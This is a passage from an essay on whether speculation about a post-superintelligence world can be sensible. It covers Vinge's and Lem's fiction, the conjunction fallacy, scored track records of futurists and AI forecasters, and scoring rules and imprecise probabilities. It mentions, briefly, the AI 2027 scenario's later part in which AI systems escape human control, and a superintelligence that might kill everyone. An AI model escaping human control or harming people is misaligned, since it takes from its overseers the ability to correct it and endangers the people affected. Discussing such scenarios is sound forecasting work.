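Vinge also wrote fantasy of this kind for a living. In 1993 he described the wall that science-fiction writers faced, and in 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that authors often kept a story intelligible by having superhuman minds "forcibly held offstage". An encyclopedia entry on the singularity in fiction lists several ways to do this, such as showing the singularity's effects on animals, using witnesses who remain human, or ending the story just before it happens.

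In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge skipped over the singularity. His characters spend the crucial years inside fields that stop time and come out to find the Earth deserted. Some think humanity was exterminated, others that it became something greater and left. A philosopher could argue in a sentence that people left behind might not be able to tell which had happened. The novel is a detective story, so the reader tries to work it out from the ruins and finds that they fit both explanations.

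Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) keeps superhuman minds at a distance. Its galaxy is divided into "Zones of Thought", and the physics of each zone limits how intelligent anything there can become. Superhuman "Powers” live at the outer edge, while the human-scale characters have their adventures further in. Vinge told Lightspeed that this was "a magical assumption". At the start of the book, human researchers follow recipes from an ancient archive and wake a malevolent Power. It is easy to warn people against following instructions they can't understand, but a reader who sees the researchers take each step also learns why competent people might do it anyway.

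*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set in the Slow Zone, where nobody can build a superhuman mind, thousands of years after technology levelled off. The characters never find out that the zones exist. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* points out, they choose the wrong direction for their next journey and only the reader knows it. The book bears on the dispute about cognitive closure because its characters have good evidence that a local limit on minds is universal. A reader who has seen them make this mistake may be slower to trust similar evidence about humans.

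### A superhuman mind that speaks

*Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, consists mainly of lectures that a superintelligent computer of the same name gives to scientists. It also includes invented documents, such as a foreword dated 2027. The American military built Golem to plan strategy, but Golem lost interest and turned to philosophy. It tells its listeners that living bodies are merely a means for the genetic code to copy itself, and that minds may have to pass through periods of silence as they grow. Another machine, more capable than Golem, doesn't speak to people at all.

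Golem's lectures show what it might be like to depend on a superhuman mind for information. They aren't a sample of superhuman thought, because Lem could give Golem only ideas that he had thought of himself. When a passage makes no sense to readers, they have to decide whether it is too deep for them or is nonsense, with little evidence except Golem's reputation. They may also realise that they had assumed a superintelligence would want to talk to us.

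### Why detail misleads

The main objection to scenarios and stories is that adding detail makes them more persuasive, even though each extra assumption makes them less probable, as it would a forecast. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only about an 11% chance of all happening, but a reader who finds every step believable can easily believe the whole story. This is a danger for scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which follows AI development month by month, although its authors have since graded some of its predictions.

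Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied violations of the conjunction rule, which is that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

In their best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda as bright, outspoken and, as a student, deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. The added detail made the answer seem more likely because it matched the description.

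Experts made the same kind of error about the future. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked some for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% when the question did not mention an invasion and 0.47% when it did.

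The forecasters' answers may be partly excusable, because nobody saw both questions and the mention of Poland may have reminded people of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. If so, the group whose question didn't mention Poland gave too low an estimate. This excuse doesn't apply to the Linda problem, because the students compared the two statements directly. The forecasters' answers do suggest, though, that a scenario can inform people by drawing their attention to a neglected possibility and also mislead them by making it seem likelier than it is. Psychologists who later trained people for a forecasting tournament taught them to imagine more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

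Stories can persuade in other ways too. Vinge felt a strong urge to agree when he read Yudkowsky's case that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. He then noticed that many successful ideologies have combined these two claims, whether or not they were true.

Writers also don't avoid the problem by saying they aren't forecasting. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) presented a diverse, fluid society of humans and machines as a vision, and warned that events would probably not follow anybody's scenarios, utopian or dystopian. But they also argued that this vision was realistic and would very probably come about if technology brought abundance, so readers should judge it as a forecast.

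### When a story is only entertainment

Defenders of scenarios can accept all this and reply that a scenario is valuable for the questions it raises, which may be good even if the events never happen. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether somebody could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The plot was improbable, but experts could investigate the question it raised and act on what they found.

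The defence fails if nobody can investigate the question, or if the answer would make no difference to anyone. A story about the future is then only entertainment, unless it introduces a possibility that readers hadn't considered or a sign they could watch for. It can still be a good story. The review *A Finite Future* (2011) calls the singularity "completely kooky" but says that Vinge invented one of the coolest universes ever because he had to find a way around the singularity, much as poets benefit from the constraints of verse.

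The same book can be part entertainment and part serious scenario. Vinge told Norwescon, a science-fiction convention, that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". But when asked in Prometheus (1999) whether the pessimism of the Slow Zone was realistic or a narrative device, he treated it as a real possibility, about as good as things could get if hardware stopped improving. Nobody needs to plan for regions of the galaxy where minds work better, but a government could usefully ask what it would do if it depended on old software that nobody understood well enough to replace.

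## How past speculation about the far future has fared

Hanson and Leitl disagreed partly about facts. Hanson thought that long-range forecasts are better than ignorance but get gradually less accurate the further ahead they reach, while Leitl thought that foresight ends when superintelligence arrives. People have since scored hundreds of old predictions, and the results mostly support Hanson about forecasting in general. They are much weaker evidence on whether foresight ends suddenly.

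### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often answered that people are bad at predicting the distant future. In 2022 he asked a firm called Arb Research to check the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so he wasn't picking people whose predictions had come true.

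Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and ignored the fiction. With help from contractors, they marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) called the results not great but not terrible. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives totals for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column of this table adds the share that was right if ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong.

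| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring ambiguous cases | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asimov** | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| **Clarke** | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| **Heinlein** | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

A writer who gets 45% of predictions right hasn't necessarily done worse than chance, because a guess at most of these claims wouldn't have had even odds of being right. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Someone who knew nothing about technology would have had little reason to pick that out of all the things a phone might do. But Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

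Arb's scorers also rated how difficult each prediction was, from things people generally knew already to things no trend pointed towards. In the two hardest grades, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, again ignoring ambiguous cases. Heinlein got only 1 of 17, so most of his correct predictions were fairly obvious.

All three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Together, they were right in 51% of the clear cases about capabilities and 35% of the other clear cases. This fits the earlier contrast between exploratory engineering and forecasts of what people will do with a technology.

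These figures probably overstate how accurate the predictions were. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb filled in the average for that writer, and undated predictions are hard to prove wrong. One passage that Arb marked as right consists mostly of questions, such as whether people would lose interest in sport if computers made the results more predictable. Heinlein predicted in one place that doctors would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two predictions had to be right. Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, though he published the full data so that others could disagree.

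In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer later tested whether language models could do the scoring. Spicer gave them a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The models found ten of these and gave seven the same score as Arb had, but they generally scored more harshly. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's.

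### Kurzweil's dates

The predictions of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the singularity, are easier to test because he gave dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019. By his own count, 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct, or 86%. He was not a neutral judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses, including a school that charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training, depended on the credibility of his vision.

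In *Assessing Kurzweil*, a 2013 project, nine volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong judged 172 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions about 2009. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers assessing 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 24% of the verdicts were true or weakly true and 67% were false or weakly false. The volunteers unanimously rejected several claims about virtual reality, including one that people would often prefer it for sex even with a partner nearby. They thought Kurzweil's best prediction was that society would still have an underclass.

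The drop from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate further into the future, since both sets came from the same book and the same theory of accelerating progress. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers and the statements were different. Some of his predictions may also have been early rather than wrong. He expected most meetings to be remote by 2019, which was false that year but much closer to true in 2020. The cause was a pandemic, so he was right for the wrong reason, as Clemmensen imagined for Mark Twain.

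A programmer who reviewed well-known futurists in 2022 graded their predictions exactly as written and was much harsher. Only four of 59 predictions by Kurzweil, taken from a list on Wikipedia, passed (7%), and no other futurist whose claims were precise enough to score did better than 10%. The reviewer found better foresight among people with detailed knowledge of a field, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who understood early how important the web would be. But the reviewer chose these people from memory because they had been right, so to know how much detailed knowledge helps, we would also need to count the well-informed executives who were wrong.

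Much of the difference between these scores comes from how scorers treat claims that are partly right. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be widely used by 2019. A generous scorer gives him credit for the neural networks, while a strict one marks the whole prediction wrong because genetic algorithms never became nearly as important.

Another early attempt shows that a hit rate alone doesn't determine whether forecasts are useful. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a long book of forecasts for the year 2000. A researcher who checked them in 2002 judged about 45% accurate overall. For computers and communications the figure was about 80%, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018). Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky, interpreted Kahn and Wiener as being 90–95% confident.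 Readers who trusted that confidence were badly misled, as Leitl feared, but anyone who discounted it by half, and by less for computers, would have learned something about the year 2000.

### What experts foresaw over 25 years

These futurists usually didn't give probabilities, so scorers had to guess how confident they were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking forecasters for probabilities. In 1988 and 1997, he gave them a list of countries and asked how likely each was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including secession. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

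Tetlock and colleagues measured error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Somebody who always says 50% has an error of 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average error of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, with an average error of 0.097 compared with 0.092.

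They also compared the forecasters with a simple rule that gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is harder to beat than uninformed guessing. The nuclear specialists beat it by a wide margin at 10 and 25 years. Both groups beat it on borders, on average across the three periods. This is the best evidence here for Hanson's view, because it includes probabilities, a fixed list of questions and a demanding benchmark.

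The study is small, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. The forecasters usually spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They would have done much worse if he had asked who would be president of the United States 25 years later.

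### Whether foresight fades or stops

Tetlock's forecasters made predictions about the same countries over three time horizons, so their answers also help show how accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the average error on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, or about 0.04 and 0.10 in total between 5 and 25 years.

But a larger error doesn't always mean less foresight, because more countries change over a longer period, which makes the questions harder. If a share p of them change and a forecaster gives each one the probability p, his average error is p(1 − p). For the 42 nuclear questions, only one of the events had happened within 5 years, compared with five within 25, so the error of this simple rule rises from about 0.02 to 0.10. The forecasters' error rose only half as much, so they did better relative to the rule over the longer period,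 although this result depends on a handful of events.

These results show no sudden drop in accuracy, but Tetlock and colleagues fitted a straight line through three dates, and a straight line can't show one. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* cites another study in which 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at up to ten years ahead, but only 14% beyond that. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, so a 20-year forecast could be off by six years. The study put all forecasts of 11 years or more in one group, so we can't tell how sudden the drop was.

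Forecasts lose accuracy faster in some subjects than in others. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Demographers can forecast this well because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. Forecasters of fashions or wars have nothing comparable to rely on.

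Leitl's cliff, however, comes at an event rather than after a fixed number of years, so it is hard to see in averages. Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of an upheaval that makes everything a forecaster knows worthless. The chance that his knowledge is still good is then 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, after 25 years, and about 13% after a century. If many forecasters face upheavals at different times, their average accuracy declines smoothly, even though each forecaster's accuracy drops suddenly. The gradual decline in the record is therefore compatible with both Hanson's view and Leitl's.

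Forecasts made before an upheaval and checked after it are a better test. The 1988 forecasters made theirs three years before the Soviet Union broke up. Their list of possible nuclear powers left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which weren't independent countries yet, and Tetlock added both in 1997. This is a mild case of the problem Leitl raised when he asked whether the terms of a forecast would still mean anything. But the questions about Pakistan and North Korea still made sense after 1991, and so did much of what specialists knew about both countries. In this case the upheaval made only some knowledge useless, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

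### Predictions about AI

Early predictions about AI were mostly far too optimistic. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this prediction as one of five cases. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended the conference, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

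Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions or from past predictions that had failed. This is a good reason not to trust a predicted date just because it comes from an AI expert. But it doesn't show that the later predictions were wrong, since someone could have better reasons for predicting AI within 20 years in 2015 than in 1965.

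Armstrong and Sotala separated these dates from conditional predictions, such as Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it was easy to copy and cheap to run. Most claims about the world after superintelligence have this form. Nobody can score them until their conditions are met, so they are missing from the record.

Larger surveys haven't solved the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers' answers varied widely and depended on the wording of the question. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain unless many respondents had no settled view.

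Recent errors have often been underestimates instead. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said that results on AI tests suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't show that the median expert's longer-term forecasts are also too slow. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) treated it as an open question whether people who are well calibrated over a few years are also well calibrated over decades. The question is still unsettled for human-level AI because nobody has yet been able to score long-term forecasts of it.

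The period in which Vinge expected the singularity, 2005 to 2030, has not ended. He named definite years because of a complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent the past 30 years promising results within 30 years. He correctly predicted that it wouldn't come before 2005, but people who thought it would never come also predicted that. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong about the timing, though he said only that he would be surprised.

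He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computer hardware to match the human brain in 10 to 40 years. In 2008 a supercomputer first performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a common estimate of what a brain can do. Other estimates are many times higher or lower, so people still can't agree whether this forecast has come true. Vinge's remark that people vastly underestimated the power and influence of the internet has fared better, although it includes no date or number to check.

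*The Gentle Singularity*, an essay Altman wrote in June 2025, makes predictions with closer dates. It says that 2026 would probably bring systems that can figure out novel insights. The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 suggests he was right, at least about that subject, if the proofs hold up. But weaker results might also have counted as "novel insights", and Altman's company built the systems and decided what to publish. He also wrote that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Factory robots have done that since the 1960s, so a fair test of this prediction requires deciding beforehand which tasks count.

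The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is more specific. Its authors graded their early predictions in February 2026 and updated the grades in July. Most forecasters never do this, but the grades were self-assigned and could cover only the opening, in which companies still use AI as a tool. A good grade for that part would be some evidence that the authors understand how AI is developing. It would be much weaker evidence for the later part, in which AI systems escape human control, because that depends on those systems' goals.

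### A world that people still run

Every prediction that anyone has scored for accuracy is about a world run by humans. Clarke expected satellites to let people talk to each other anywhere on Earth, and he could assume that they would want to. Tetlock's specialists could assume that governments fear their neighbours. A forecaster who gets 45% right with the help of such assumptions may do far worse where they don't hold, and we can't tell from the record how much worse.

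The record of forecasters' mistakes is easier to apply to a singularity, because humans make those forecasts too. Kahn and Wiener were too confident, Kurzweil graded his own predictions too generously, and AI researchers gave different answers depending on how the question was worded. There is no reason to expect people to avoid these mistakes when they write about superintelligence, and they may make worse ones, since no results will come in to correct them. We therefore have better evidence for discounting such forecasts than for thinking them accurate, which supports Leitl's view more than Hanson's. But a discounted forecast can still be better than none, as it was for a cautious reader of Kahn and Wiener.

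The three science-fiction writers' better record on capabilities may partly carry over to predictions about a superintelligence, since it would have to work with the same physical facts as human engineers. But the writers were guessing what human engineers would build within a few decades. Their record is a reason to trust claims about what a superintelligence could do more than claims about how it would live, though it doesn't show that either kind is reliable.

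Tetlock's results are also mixed on whether studying a subject helps people predict it. Nuclear specialists foresaw more than other people, but specialists in borders didn't, and few people could have said beforehand which group would have the advantage. Someone who has spent years studying how training shapes an AI system's goals might or might not have such an advantage.

Even the nuclear specialists' success depended on there being no nuclear war. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if one had occurred before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared. They may have been right to think a war unlikely, but a single war would have made them look no better informed than anyone else. The arrival of superintelligence could upset far more forecasts, and no forecaster's predictions have yet been tested by such an event.

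## What a standard for sensible speculation should require

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the world after superintelligence against results, so people have to judge it by other standards. Hanson faced this problem in July 1998 when he asked what a "sensible" speculation was. Nobody gave him a definition, but the participants' objections show what standards they had in mind.

### Four standards from 1998

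Leitl came closest to requiring certainty. He told Hanson that "you can't be sure what actually happens" and treated that as the main point. A standard that required certainty would also rule out weather forecasts, because a meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't sure what will happen.

He also made a more reasonable demand, for a method that other people could inspect. He half-jokingly asked for a copy of the algorithm that assigned the probabilities. On 21 July he told Hanson that people can't communicate intuitive insights, and that a graph or a table of numbers is shorter than a verbal argument and harder to misinterpret. He was wary of people who think mathematics fits the real world perfectly, but he thought a shared formal language would help a great deal. Forecasters can make their reasoning easier to inspect by writing down their assumptions and probabilities.

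Clemmensen wanted a derivation from first principles, or at least an answer he could check against them. He accepted the temperature of a black hole as something people can work out in this way. Stephen Hawking published the result in 1974:

T = ħc³/(8πGMk),

where M is the black hole's mass and the other letters are constants of nature. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should have a temperature of about 0.00000006 kelvin, which is so far below the temperature of the space around it that nobody has been able to measure it. Clemmensen was therefore willing to trust a number that nobody had tested, because it follows from theories that people have tested in other ways.

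But derivation is too strict as a general requirement. By the 1950s doctors had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody could have derived this from chemistry. Derivation is also too lax, because a forecaster can reason correctly from bad assumptions, as Clemmensen suspected Hanson of doing in his paper on space colonization.

Hanson's standard for sensible speculation was any improvement on what an ancestor could have forecast in 1898. This allows ordinary forecasting, but it also allows improvements too small to matter to anyone. On 20 July, Clemmensen asserted that the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity would probably happen. Yet three days earlier he had been willing to give Hanson credit for better physics, which excludes more futures. He can hold both views only if those exclusions are irrelevant, and to judge whether they are,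 he would have to say what decision he had in mind.

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". In his view, we can predict something if we don't have to give every possible future the same probability. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the information available beforehand justified giving a Clinton win a very high probability.

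This is a sensible account of what a forecaster does, but taken literally it is too lax, because an astrologer also thinks some futures are likelier than others. Nielsen clearly meant probabilities based on good information, so a standard has to specify what makes information good. Unequal probabilities aren't necessary for knowledge either. A casino that has thoroughly tested its roulette wheel assigns every number the same probability, and can therefore predict its yearly takings quite accurately.

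### Claims that nobody may be left to check

Popper's best-known standard is falsifiability, which requires a scientific claim to rule out something that people could observe. He complained that followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event, so no event could show they were wrong. This standard would help with Clemmensen's worry that clever people build elaborate belief systems and then agree on them.

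Falsifiability is harder to apply to forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the probability may still have been right. Testing probabilities requires many forecasts, and there may be only one singularity.

The standard also shouldn't restrict speculation to claims that people could live to see refuted. Such a rule would allow the prediction that a superintelligence will kill everybody within ten years of its creation, because if this is false, the survivors will find out. It would forbid the prediction that at least one person will survive those ten years, because if this is false, nobody will be left to notice. But anyone who gives extinction a 20% chance has to give survival an 80% chance, so it makes no sense to allow speculation about one and forbid it about the other.

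Popper accepted a similar asymmetry in science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can refute the claim that a black one exists. Scientists looking for general laws can accept this, but a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous project can't, because it has to consider both the chance of disaster and the chance of success.

Forecasters can still use part of Popper's idea. A prediction of human extinction usually depends on other claims, such as one about how training shapes an AI system's goals, and people can test some of those claims in advance.

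### Measuring ignorance in bits

Weather forecasters also need to compare probabilities. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, proposed a score that they called ignorance:

IGN = −log₂ f,

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. The score is in bits, and lower is better. Suppose you have a forecast, and a friend who knows the outcome wants to send it to you in the shortest code that suits the forecast. Your ignorance is the length of the message. If you gave the outcome a probability of one half, your friend needs one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

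For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes, which happen 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time. Somebody who gives each a probability of 1/4 always scores 2 bits. Somebody whose probabilities match the true frequencies scores, on average,

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

A third person gives the most common outcome 97% and each of the other three 1%. He scores 0.04 bits when he is right and 6.6 bits when he is wrong. Although he correctly picked the most common outcome, he is wrong half the time, so he averages about 3.3 bits. This is much worse than the score of the person who gave all four outcomes the same probability.

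Roulston and Smith show what these differences would mean to a gambler. Suppose a bookmaker sets the odds as if the four outcomes were equally likely, and a gambler bets all his money each round, dividing it among the outcomes according to his own probabilities. In the long run, his money is multiplied each round by 2 raised to the power of his advantage in bits. The forecaster who scores 1.75 has an advantage of a quarter of a bit, so his money grows by about 19% a round. The overconfident forecaster loses about 61% a round. They think it reasonable to call a forecast "worse than useless" if it is confident but less accurate than a forecast based only on how often each outcome usually happens.

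The overconfident forecaster could do much better without learning anything new. If he moved his probabilities halfway toward equal ones, he would give 61% to the most common outcome and 13% to each of the others. His average score would be about 1.83 bits, which is better than he would get by assigning equal probabilities. So a reader who discounts an overconfident book of forecasts can still learn something from it.

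Roulston and Smith derive a similar result for forecasts that take the form of a bell curve. If the centre of the forecast may be wrong, the forecaster should make the curve wider than he otherwise would. The best width satisfies

s² = t² + b²,

where s is the standard deviation of the forecast, t is that of the thing he is forecasting and b is how far off-centre he is. For instance, if temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 3 degrees and his central estimate is 4 degrees too high, he should use 5 degrees. A forecaster who knows how far off people like him have usually been can therefore work out how much to widen his own forecast.

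A forecaster always expects his own probabilities to score best, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. He should also avoid giving a probability of zero to anything that isn't truly impossible, because his score becomes infinitely bad if it happens. Roulston and Smith call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

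Speculation is informative if its probabilities produce a lower average score than an ignorant forecaster's. That average depends on the true frequencies, which nobody knows. If the sceptics are right and the four outcomes are equally likely, the forecaster who gave them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 averages 2.25 bits, which is worse than the 2 bits from giving each outcome 1/4. We can have good reasons to expect a forecast to be informative, but we can't measure whether it is before any results come in.

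The score also doesn't measure how useful a forecast is. A bit of information about a superintelligence's taste in music counts as much as a bit about whether it will leave anyone alive. Roulston and Smith note that a forecast's value to a particular person depends on what that person can do about the outcomes and how much each outcome matters.

### Equal shares of what?

The ignorant person in the example scored 2 bits because he divided the possibilities into four. Suppose he had instead divided them into the most common outcome and "something else", given each a probability of one half, and then split the half for "something else" equally among the other three outcomes. He would have averaged about 1.79 bits, nearly as good as the perfect forecaster, without knowing any more than before.

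Splitting one motive in Clemmensen's list into two also changed the probability of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* reports that Terrence Fine, an electrical engineer who wrote about theories of probability, thought this was unavoidable. Someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about ways of combining or subdividing them, but assigning equal probabilities gives different results depending on how the alternatives are divided.

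Measuring something on a natural scale does not solve the problem, because the probability can depend on which scale is used. The Encyclopedia describes a puzzle, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less? If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8.

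People who speculate about superintelligence have to choose which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Suppose somebody knows only that by a certain date it will have spread no more than 100 light years from Earth. The chance that it has stayed within 50 light years is 1/2 if he treats all distances as equally likely, but 1/8 if he treats all volumes of settled space as equally likely.

Equal probabilities work well in some cases. If there is a prize behind one of three doors and you have no clue which, you should give each door 1/3, because nobody would seriously divide the possibilities in another way. Physicists also use equal probabilities successfully, but they had to learn from experiments what to treat as equally likely. If two distinguishable particles are put at random into two boxes, there are four arrangements, and the chance that both are in the left box is 1/4. Photons are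 not distinguishable, so there are only three arrangements and the chance is 1/3. Two electrons can't share a box at all if each box is a single quantum state. A physicist who chose one of these rules without evidence would usually have chosen the wrong one.

Some people prefer the principle of maximum entropy, under which a forecaster chooses the most evenly spread probabilities consistent with what he knows. This lets him use his evidence, but he still needs a list of outcomes to assign probabilities to.

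It is better to compare forecasts with a definite rival than with ignorance in general. Weather forecasters often compare theirs with the average climate for the time of year. Tetlock's simple rule about how many countries would change was such a rival, and so was Hanson's ancestor. The ancestor was a bad forecaster of 2098, but he had particular beliefs, so we can ask whether a modern forecast should do better than his. In this respect Hanson's test was better than a comparison with Clemmensen's uniform distribution.

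### Ranges instead of single numbers

Clemmensen may not have needed a uniform distribution. His original complaint to Hanson was that he could not defend any particular probability, which is different from believing that all the possibilities are equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan on a similar distinction between being indifferent and being undecided. A slightly higher salary will settle your choice between two jobs if you are indifferent between them, but it may not if you are undecided because the jobs are so different.

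Imprecise probabilities represent indecision with a set of probabilities, like the opinions of a committee, instead of a single one. Suppose an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3, while the probability of drawing a blue one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Giving all three colours a probability of 1/3 would hide the fact that you know the proportion of red marbles but not of blue ones. Many people notice this difference and would rather bet on red than blue.

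Giving ranges suits speculation about superintelligence, because we have good evidence on some questions and hardly any on others. A forecaster can give a narrow range for a claim about physics and a wide one for a claim about motives.

However, the range can't be as wide as possible. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that very imprecise beliefs can make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose we find evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A committee member who gave the claim 20% should move to 50%, and one who gave it 50% should move to 80%. If the committee's range was 20–50%, it becomes 50–80%, so the committee has learned something. But if the range included every probability between 0% and 100%, it stays the same, because as each member moves up, another who started lower takes his place.

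Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs doesn't have this problem. He thinks rational beliefs should respond to evidence and not to how a situation is described, and argues that imprecise probabilities do better than single ones on both counts. He also offers a solution to the puzzle about the factory. But even if he is right, somebody who wants to learn about superintelligence has to start by excluding some opinions as unreasonable, because a sceptic who excludes none can't learn from any discovery, even though he can't be wrong.

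A range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if a certain danger is real. It is worth buying if the probability of the danger is above 5%. If the committee's estimates range from 10% to 60%, the whole committee agrees to buy it without having to settle on a number. If they range from 1% to 60%, the committee is divided, and the most useful research would test the lowest estimates.

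### Six criteria

People who want to judge a claim about the world after superintelligence should ask whether it meets these criteria:

1. The forecaster has stated the assumptions.
2. The claim depends on a mechanism that would work even if the mind were very unlike ours.
3. The evidence supports the claim better than it supports rival claims.
4. The forecaster's confidence is in proportion to that support.
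5. Some early sign would count against the claim.
6. The claim could change a decision.

Stating assumptions lets others find mistakes. Clemmensen found the weak point in the colonization paper within hours because Hanson had written his assumptions down. He could not have done that with a vague remark that life will go on.

The requirement about mechanisms is meant to catch claims that rest on unstated assumptions about human nature. Someone might predict that a superintelligence would get lonely, because a person in its position would. But humans evolved in groups and needed companions to survive, and a machine may have no such history. A claim about how much energy a computer needs doesn't depend on this kind of assumption. Forecasters may still reason about humanlike minds, as Hanson did with brain emulations, if they state that they are assuming the likeness and justify it.

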